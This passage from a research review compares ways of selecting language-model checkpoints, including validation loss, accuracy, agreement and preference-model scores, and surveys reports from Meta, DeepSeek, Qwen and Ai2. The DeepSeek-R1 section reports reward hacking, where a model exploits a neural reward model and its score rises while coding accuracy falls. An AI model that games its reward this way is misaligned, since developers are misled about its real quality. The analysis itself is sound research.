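Shared bias probably doesn't explain the whole 13-point gap between epochs 2 and 11. The epoch 2 checkpoint had received only about 125 weight updates, so it may have been worse by almost any standard. The bias matters more when checkpoints are close in quality, as they usually are late in a run.

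### Accuracy, agreement and validation loss

Chang and colleagues used verifiable accuracy as the criterion, measured on problems that had played no part in the choice. They compared three rules on the same checkpoints, with the same validation questions for each:

- **Generated accuracy.** Each checkpoint answers the questions, and the rule keeps the one with the most correct answers.
- **Checkpoint agreement.** For each question, the rule finds the answer that most checkpoints give, then keeps the checkpoint that gives the majority's answer most often. If seven of eleven checkpoints say that the bakery has 78 rolls left, those seven earn a point. This requires no answer key, but it rewards a mistake that most checkpoints make.
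- **Validation loss.** The rule keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

The mathematics results cover 60 runs, with about 300 validation questions per run. The team then trained 12 new models on common-sense questions, with 1,024 validation questions per model, and fixed the analysis plan and checkpoint choices before looking at any test results. The table gives the difference in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

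| Rule | Mathematics, compared with validation loss | Mathematics, compared with last checkpoint | Common sense, compared with validation loss | Common sense, compared with last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
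| Validation loss | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Both rules that use generated answers clearly beat validation loss, but neither detectably beat the last checkpoint. Selecting by validation loss was worse than not selecting. The mathematics runs covered 19 configurations, each a combination of model, dataset and training method. Selecting by the accuracy of generated answers did better than the last checkpoint in nine configurations and worse in ten.

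This makes the older evidence for preference-model scores less convincing. Ouyang and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues both compare their rule with validation loss, which is a weak baseline. InstructGPT's SFT models kept improving with more epochs, so keeping a late checkpoint without scoring any might have worked about as well.

The result is also discouraging for any proxy for accuracy. Choosing checkpoints by generated accuracy, which measures the criterion itself, gained almost nothing over taking the last checkpoint. A preference-model score would have to do better while measuring accuracy less directly. Its one advantage is that it works on prompts without an answer key, so a developer can use thousands of them.

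More prompts might not help much, because even the best choice of checkpoint may gain little in these runs. On the full test set, a run's best checkpoint was on average 0.97 points more accurate than its last, but some of that lead was luck. To find out how much, Chang and colleagues chose the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test problems and measured its lead over the last checkpoint on both halves. The lead was 1.33 points on the half used for the choice and only 0.05 on the other half.

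The researchers also varied the number of validation questions, which helps to separate noise from bias. Using the full set of mathematics questions instead of 32 improved the checkpoints chosen by generated accuracy by 0.32 points and those chosen by agreement by 0.29. Those chosen by validation loss improved by 0.05, with an interval that includes zero. More data made the loss more precise but not a better guide, as one would expect from a rule that consistently picks the wrong checkpoint. On the common-sense questions, the interval for validation loss was too wide to show whether more data helped.

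Keeping the last checkpoint is a strong rule for short SFT runs like these, which lasted between 249 and 756 steps. It is much weaker when the run trains on a preference-model score, and it lost 4.1 points in Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run. Chang and colleagues point out that an interval containing zero doesn't show that two rules are equally good. Across 12 existing runs, with 1,024 validation questions from GSM8K, choosing by generated accuracy gained 0.35 points over keeping the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.36 to 1.34.

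### Reward on the hardest questions

In reinforcement learning, accuracy can differ a lot even between neighbouring checkpoints. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose choosing among them with data already logged during training, which requires almost no extra computation. They trained three models of at most about a billion parameters on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, saving ten checkpoints per run. Each model wrote eight answers to each training question and received rewards for correct ones.

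Their rule scores a checkpoint as follows:

1. Take the questions from the 100 training steps just before the checkpoint.
2. Measure the model's uncertainty on each question by averaging $-\log p$ over the tokens of each answer, then over the eight answers.
3. Keep the few percent of questions with the highest uncertainty (3% to 10% for the models trained on GSM8K).
4. Average the rewards on those questions.

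The rule keeps the questions with the highest uncertainty, on the reasoning that every decent checkpoint solves the easy questions, so the hard ones are more useful for telling which checkpoint is better. The alternatives tested were choosing by average training reward over the same 100 steps, choosing by average reward on separate validation questions, taking the last checkpoint, and a version of the rule that keeps the questions with the highest rewards.

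Nguyen and colleagues used three models, three training sets and four benchmarks, which gives 36 comparisons. By their count, which includes near-ties, the uncertainty rule was best in 20 of them. The table averages their published accuracies over the models and training sets.

| Rule | MATH-500 (%) | Minerva Math (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 38.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
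| Validation reward | 38.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 19.8 |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 20.4 |
| Questions with highest reward | 38.1 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| Questions with highest uncertainty | 39.1 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 23.1 |

Most of the improvement over the last checkpoint comes from MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and both results are doubtful evidence. For each model and training set, the team chose the percentage of questions to keep that gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500, so that benchmark isn't an independent test. AMC 2023 has only 50 problems, so a gain of 2.8 points is between one and two problems. On the other two benchmarks, the rule gained 0.4 points on one and nothing on the other. The idea may still be sound, but it needs a test with more problems and a percentage fixed in advance.

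Selecting checkpoints by average reward on validation questions, the usual method, was no better overall than keeping the last checkpoint. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' findings for supervised fine-tuning.

None of this tests a preference-model score, because the rewards measure whether an answer is correct. A developer couldn't simply substitute a preference model, either. Its scores include an unknown constant for each prompt, and these constants wouldn't cancel when comparing checkpoints because this rule scores each checkpoint on different questions.

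*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) also considered the spread of rewards in its PPO runs, choosing a checkpoint with a high mean reward from before the spread fell sharply. A narrow spread can be a sign of mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same response every time, but the spread also narrows when a model becomes consistently good. The paper doesn't compare its chosen checkpoints with those that other rules would have picked.

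### A trial that would settle more

None of these trials chooses a checkpoint by preference-model score and then evaluates the choice by verifiable accuracy. The closest in form is *PRAGREST*, in which Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to understand implied meaning. For example, one test question is what a man wants when he tells his wife that the shirt he hopes to wear is creased. The training reward depended mainly on whether a language model judged that an answer matched a reference answer.

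Park and colleagues saved a checkpoint at every training step, had the same judge mark each one's answers to about 600 new questions, and kept the checkpoint with the most answers marked correct. They then tested it on three benchmarks with fixed answers. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 5.4 points higher than before training. The judge had reference answers, so it was checking correctness rather than predicting preference. The study did not test any other selection rule, so the 5.4-point gain combines the effects of training and selection.

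A more decisive trial could borrow most of its design from Chang and colleagues:

1. Train several models on several datasets, with more than one random seed for each combination. Include SFT runs, runs that train on a preference-model score and runs that train on checkable answers, and analyse each kind separately.
2. Fix the list of checkpoints before scoring anything.
3. Use one set of prompts for selection and another for testing, with no overlap between either set and the training data.
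4. Have every checkpoint answer the selection prompts once, and apply all the rules to those answers.
5. Record each rule's choice before measuring accuracy on the test problems.
6. Report each rule's gain over the last checkpoint and its selection regret, using separate halves of the test problems to identify the best checkpoint and to measure the regret. Give confidence intervals that treat a whole configuration as one observation.

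The rules should include choosing by the score of a preference model not used in training, the score of the one used in training (if there is one), validation loss, the accuracy of generated answers, and checkpoint agreement, as well as taking the last checkpoint. Agreement is an important comparison because, like preference scoring, it works without an answer key, at least where answers are short enough to compare. It would also be worth adding one rule that picks the checkpoint with the longest answers and another that picks the one with the shortest. If either rule chose as well as the preference model, the result would give no reason to think that the model's score measures reasoning.

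The trial would have to be large. Chang and colleagues tested 19 configurations, and their interval for the gain from choosing checkpoints by generated accuracy instead of taking the last one was about 0.34 points either side of the estimate. If the gain from choosing by preference-model score varied as much, narrowing the interval to 0.2 points either side would take about 55 configurations. Runs that train on the score may need fewer, since the differences between their checkpoints can be much larger.

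The researchers should also repeat the selection with different numbers of prompts, from a few dozen to several thousand. Regret is probably due to sampling noise if it keeps falling as they add prompts, and to bias if it levels off well above zero.

Some of these trials may be possible without training new models. Chang and colleagues have released their prediction records for 1,038 checkpoints. If the records contain full solutions and not only final answers, a preference model could score them. With about 310 validation answers per checkpoint, this would take roughly 320,000 passes through the model. It would test the score on SFT runs, where the last checkpoint is hard to beat, but not on runs that train on the score.

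## What open-weight developers report about choosing checkpoints

Developers who release a model's weights usually publish a technical report on how they trained it. These reports show what teams relied on to choose checkpoints for models they released, and some teams admit to problems. But each team followed only one procedure, so the reports can't show how much better or worse another selection rule would have done.

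### Llama 2: reward scores first, people later

The fullest record is *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Meta turned its Llama 2 language model into a chat assistant, Llama 2-Chat. Meta trained the assistant on human feedback in five rounds, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In each round, it trained several variants and chose among them by how much the latest reward models' scores had improved. This saved money and sped up the work, since people evaluated only the major versions.

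The team had trained the variants differently, so choosing among them resembled InstructGPT's search over training settings more than a choice among the checkpoints of one run. Each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, and the team used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The paper doesn't specify whether those evaluations included reward-model scores.

Meta trained two preference models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on about 1.4 million comparisons by its own annotators plus public data. The two models measured rather similar things. On the safety test pairs, the safety model agreed with annotators 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Campbell and Fiske's criterion of discriminant validity would call for a larger gap, although Meta had mixed safety comparisons into the helpfulness model's training data, which would narrow it. The gap was wider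 on the helpfulness pairs, where the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%.

The reward models also supplied the training signal. Until RLHF-V4, the team sampled several answers to each prompt from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned on the one that the best reward model available at the time scored highest. After that, they added PPO. A variant could therefore score well partly because training had reinforced whatever the reward model overrates. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing Goodhart's law, and describe several checks.

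### Meta's checks on the score

The team first compared reward-model scores with ratings from three annotators, who judged answers to a set of test prompts on a 7-point scale. The average score rose with the rating for both helpfulness and safety, and the team concluded that the reward models were well calibrated overall.

This is useful evidence, because selection also relies on averages. But the ratings covered the whole scale, and the variants in one round probably differed by a fraction of a point. The check also pooled the answers, so its curve might not reveal that a new version's answers scored higher than their ratings justified. A separate curve for each version would show whether an answer rated 5 scored the same whichever version wrote it.

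As a second check, the team trained another reward model on a range of public preference datasets and used it alongside Meta's own. Touvron and colleagues write that they had "not yet observed any such divergence" between their measure and human preferences, but they give no figures. The two kinds of reward model also weren't fully independent, since Meta's own had been trained partly on public preference data. Their scores would have diverged over a preference peculiar to Meta's annotators, but not over one found in all the datasets, such as a preference for confident answers.

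Meta's team suggests that frequent updates may have prevented divergence. Annotators compared new answers every week, including answers from the latest model before another round began. Meta collected 14 batches of comparisons, while Baldo and colleagues retrained their preference model once and still saw quality fall. Meta's training was probably also gentler, since fine-tuning a model on the best of several answers changes it less than a long PPO run does.

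As a last check, the team had the new version and the previous one write answers for the next batch of annotation, so people compared the two on fresh prompts at no extra cost. This is arguably the best check, because it tests the decision the team had made.

The paper describes one regression, which none of the automatic measures seems to have caught. The team noticed by reading RLHF-V3's output that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. At about this point, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT according to the reward models. The team had trained RLHF-V3 only on answers from RLHF-V2. In later rounds it added the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem. Rhyming poems are a small share of any general set of prompts, so an average score can rise while a model gets much worse at writing them.

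The reward models' task also got harder as Llama 2-Chat improved. Annotators increasingly marked the better of two answers as only negligibly better, or said they were unsure. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 54.7% of such pairs, compared with 80.7% of pairs where one answer was significantly better.

### Three judges of Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT

Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT using its own reward models, GPT-4 and human raters. The reward models gave Llama 2-Chat the largest lead. GPT-4, which the team expected to be more neutral, gave the latest version a smaller lead, with a win rate of just over 60%. Human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on 36% of prompts and ChatGPT on 32.5%, and judged the other 31.5% to be ties. Excluding ties, Llama 2-Chat won on 53% of prompts.

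The automatic judges used 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, while the people used about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. Some of the difference in results may come from the different prompts. Still, the lead shrinks with each judge that was less involved in training the model.

Meta's reward model agreed with Meta's annotators on 63.2% of the answer pairs in the helpfulness test, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4. Yet GPT-4's overall comparison of Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT was closer to people's. These results are compatible because the test pairs came from versions of Llama 2-Chat. If the reward model favored Llama 2-Chat's style, it would raise both scores in a test pair equally, but it would raise only Llama 2-Chat's score in a comparison with ChatGPT.

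A constant bonus of this kind would also cancel when the team compared two variants of Llama 2-Chat, so it need not have distorted the selection. It would have distorted it if the style grew stronger from round to round as the team kept training on the responses that the reward model scored highest. Checking this would require human ratings of the variants that the team rejected.

Human ratings are also limited by disagreement among raters. Touvron and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and was towards the lower end for closely matched models such as Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually even more closely matched, so validating a choice between them with human raters takes many more ratings than comparing dissimilar models.

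Meta's single-turn prompts covered factual questions, writing, help with language, recommendations and dialogue. The team acknowledges that the set contained no coding or reasoning prompts. Even a close match between the reward scores and the human ratings would therefore not be evidence that the scores measure reasoning. The human evaluation lacked what the 1950s psychologists called content validity for that purpose.

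### DeepSeek-R1: a helpfulness score against a coding test

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature* later that year. Programs supplied most of the rewards, for instance by checking mathematics answers against the correct ones or running code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

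For general requests, where no program can check the answer, the team trained two reward models. The helpfulness model is a preference model, but the preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier language model, and not from people. The team built the data as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers randomised.
2. The team averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference.
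3. It balanced the data so that preferred and rejected answers were of similar length overall.

This left 66,000 pairs, all on questions that don't call for reasoning. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, not the reasoning that R1 writes first. The safety model scores the reasoning too. It was trained on single responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", so it is a reward model but not a preference model in the sense used here.

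The supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* charts one run with the helpfulness model. Over about 700 steps, the reward rose while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The team calls this reward hacking. The chart's Codeforces axis runs from 28% to 36% of attempts solved, so the loss was at most about 8 percentage points.

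The chart compares a preference-model score with verifiable accuracy in the same run, which few other published results do, so it bears directly on checkpoint selection. A developer who kept the highest-scoring checkpoint would have lost some coding ability. But the chart doesn't show that helpfulness fell, and the model may have become more helpful while its coding skills decayed, which can happen when training concentrates on other tasks. Human ratings would show whether the model became more helpful, and the supplement's discussion of the run includes none. Either way, a preference model trained only on non-reasoning questions shouldn't be expected to identify the checkpoint that is best at coding.

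DeepSeek responded by limiting how long the model trained on these rewards. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. Rewards for correct answers continued throughout. In describing this stage, the team doesn't explain how it chose 400 or say whether it compared checkpoints near the end.

The main paper also gives results for four earlier models from the project. AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, which are based on a language model's judgments, can be used here as a proxy for preference scores. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and CNMO 2024 is a mathematics olympiad for Chinese school students.

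| Model | Last stage of training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | CNMO 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with no SFT | 24.7 | 75.8 | 88.1 |
| R1-Dev1 | SFT on a small set of readable reasoning | 50.1 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 55.8 | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 62.1 | 71.2 | 77.3 |
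| R1 | Reinforcement learning, with preference rewards at the end | 87.6 | 71.5 | 78.8 |

AlpacaEval ranks the last four models in the same order as the two reasoning tests, a Spearman correlation of 1. Including R1-Zero, which has the lowest win rate but the highest accuracy, lowers the correlation to 0 on both tests. R1-Zero's answers are hard to read and sometimes mix English with Chinese. A test of discriminant validity needs a model like this, because without it a developer could easily conclude from this table that preference tracks reasoning, when the two matched only because both had improved from stage to stage.

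The step from R1-Dev3 to R1 raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 25.5 points, GPQA accuracy by 0.3 and CNMO accuracy by 1.5. A short period of training on preference rewards, alongside rewards for correctness, therefore did no visible damage to reasoning on these tests but improved it little. The jump in win rate was a very poor guide to the change in reasoning.

DeepSeek accepted lower accuracy to stop its model from mixing languages. The team added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In an experiment with a smaller model, this slightly lowered coding performance and left mathematics about the same. The team kept the reward because people find the output easier to read, so accuracy alone would have been the wrong criterion for choosing between the smaller model's versions with and without it.

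The supplement also reports that when the team had its reasoning models always choose the most probable next token, results varied a lot from one checkpoint to another. The team therefore sampled between 4 and 64 answers to each question and averaged the results. A developer who scores only one answer per prompt may be choosing between checkpoints based on chance differences.

### Qwen2.5 and reward-model benchmarks

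Alibaba's Qwen team also treated reasoning separately. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes two stages of reinforcement learning. The first covered skills the team considered hard for a reward model to evaluate, including reasoning, factuality and instruction-following. For this stage, the team checked answers by running code or matching them to known solutions, with some human review, and used DPO to train on about 150,000 pairs of passing and failing answers. The team used a reward model only in the second stage, which aimed at qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness.

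The separation wasn't complete, because the team used a reward model together with annotated answers to filter solutions when it prepared mathematics examples for SFT. The annotated answers make the reward model's mistakes matter less.

The team tested its reward model, Qwen2.5-RM-72B, against three others. Each cell gives a percentage, and PPE's two halves appear separately.

| Test | Nemotron-4 340B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron 70B | Athene 70B | Qwen2.5-RM 72B |
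|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.0 | 94.1 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
| RMB | 59.8 | 64.6 | 74.0 | 68.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.6 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| PPE, human votes | 59.3 | 64.3 | 66.5 | 64.8 |
| Chinese preferences (in-house) | 50.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 61.3 |

Athene scores lowest on RewardBench and highest on RMB. Nemotron-4 340B is second on RewardBench and last on every other benchmark. It also produced the lowest-rated language model in Frick and colleagues' Arena experiment. The Qwen team suggests that tuning reward models for one benchmark can make them worse on others, and advises against relying on a single test.

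The team then reports a more basic problem. Over repeated experiments, it noticed that a higher score on these benchmarks didn't reliably lead to a better language model after reinforcement learning. The team gives no figures, so on its own this observation is only an experienced team's impression, but it agrees with the controlled tests that Malik and colleagues published the following year.

Touvron and colleagues at Meta had been more optimistic than the Qwen team, writing that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better Llama 2-Chat. The two teams were probably talking about different measurements. Meta tested its reward models on fresh comparisons of its own model's answers, whereas Qwen's remark concerns general benchmarks, most of them public, with answers from many sources. For a developer choosing between these tests, fresh comparisons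 of its own model's answers are more trustworthy.

Qwen's reward-model training data are a better example to follow for checkpoint selection than its benchmark results. The Qwen team trained the reward model on answers from Qwen checkpoints at various stages of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so it has at least been trained on the kinds of answers it would have to compare. Kutalev and Markoff's preference model, which was trained on answers from other companies' models, was barely better than chance at comparing answers from their own.

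### Ai2's models and the stated criteria

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, releases training data and code along with weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2's developers chose settings for SFT and DPO by trying a range of them on earlier development checkpoints. They evaluated the resulting models on five categories of benchmarks and on a separate suite they call "unseen".

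For the last stage, OLMo 2's developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They report that benchmark results improved along with the reward. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they changed the training algorithm, so this stage no longer needed a reward model.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports an unusually direct test of which of two 7-billion-parameter models to train further. One had been trained only with SFT, and the other had also gone through DPO. The developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on each and compared the results. The SFT model nearly caught up on some hard tasks, such as the AIME 2025 mathematics exam. On tasks that reinforcement learning didn't improve, such as AlpacaEval, the DPO model often kept its lead. The SFT model never outperformed the DPO model, so the developers used the DPO model.

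This tests predictive validity, but it requires a training run for every candidate. That is practical for two candidates but not for thirty checkpoints, so a predictor that takes little compute, such as RewardRank, would be valuable if it worked well.

The table lists the decisions in these five reports and the grounds that the developers give for them.

| Model | Decision | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
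| Llama 2-Chat | Which variant to keep in each round | Improvement in the latest reward models' scores, with human evaluation of major versions |
| Llama 2-Chat | When to stop PPO | Evaluations on held-out prompts, of an unspecified kind |
| DeepSeek-R1 | How long to train on preference rewards | Only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training may lead to reward hacking |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Which checkpoint of the final run to release | None in the account of training |
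| Qwen2.5 | Which checkpoint to keep after each stage | None in the account of post-training, which gives two epochs of SFT and one of DPO |
| OLMo 2 | Settings for SFT and DPO | Trials on earlier development checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 | Whether reinforcement learning starts from the SFT or the DPO model | Benchmark results after reinforcement learning from each |

Only Meta reports using a preference-model score to choose a model. The Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 teams don't explain how they chose checkpoints. They may have kept the last one from each stage and not thought this worth mentioning. Keeping the last checkpoint worked well in Chang and colleagues' SFT runs, but it is riskier after a stage that trained on preference rewards, unless the stage was as short as DeepSeek's.

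### Rejected checkpoints and unreported failures

Selection regret depends on the quality of the checkpoints a developer didn't choose, which outsiders can rarely examine. Even Ai2 doesn't release all of its checkpoints. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained OLMo 2, matched Ai2's SFT settings almost exactly but had to start from a different checkpoint because the one in Ai2's training log isn't public.

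The available checkpoints often come from the ends of training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct models, and six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. Researchers can use such a collection to see what each stage does, but not how well a score separates checkpoints within a stage.

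Intermediate checkpoints exist for some runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used four from the pre-training of Olmo 3, starting at step 8,000, and Patel and colleagues used several from the post-training of Olmo 3 Think. Researchers could score the post-training checkpoints with a preference model and compare the scores with accuracy, without training anything. But the reinforcement learning behind Think used verifiable rewards, so the results wouldn't show what happens when a model is trained on preference scores.

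The reports also leave out some failures. A team that notices it has picked a bad checkpoint will usually pick another and report that one. DeepSeek's report of falling Codeforces results and Qwen's doubts about benchmarks are fairly credible because neither makes the developer look good. Meta's statement that it had seen no divergence deserves less weight because it came from the team whose method was in question and included no figures. Developers could make such statements much easier to check without releasing more weights. If they published the preference-model score and benchmark accuracy of every saved checkpoint, readers could calculate the regret.
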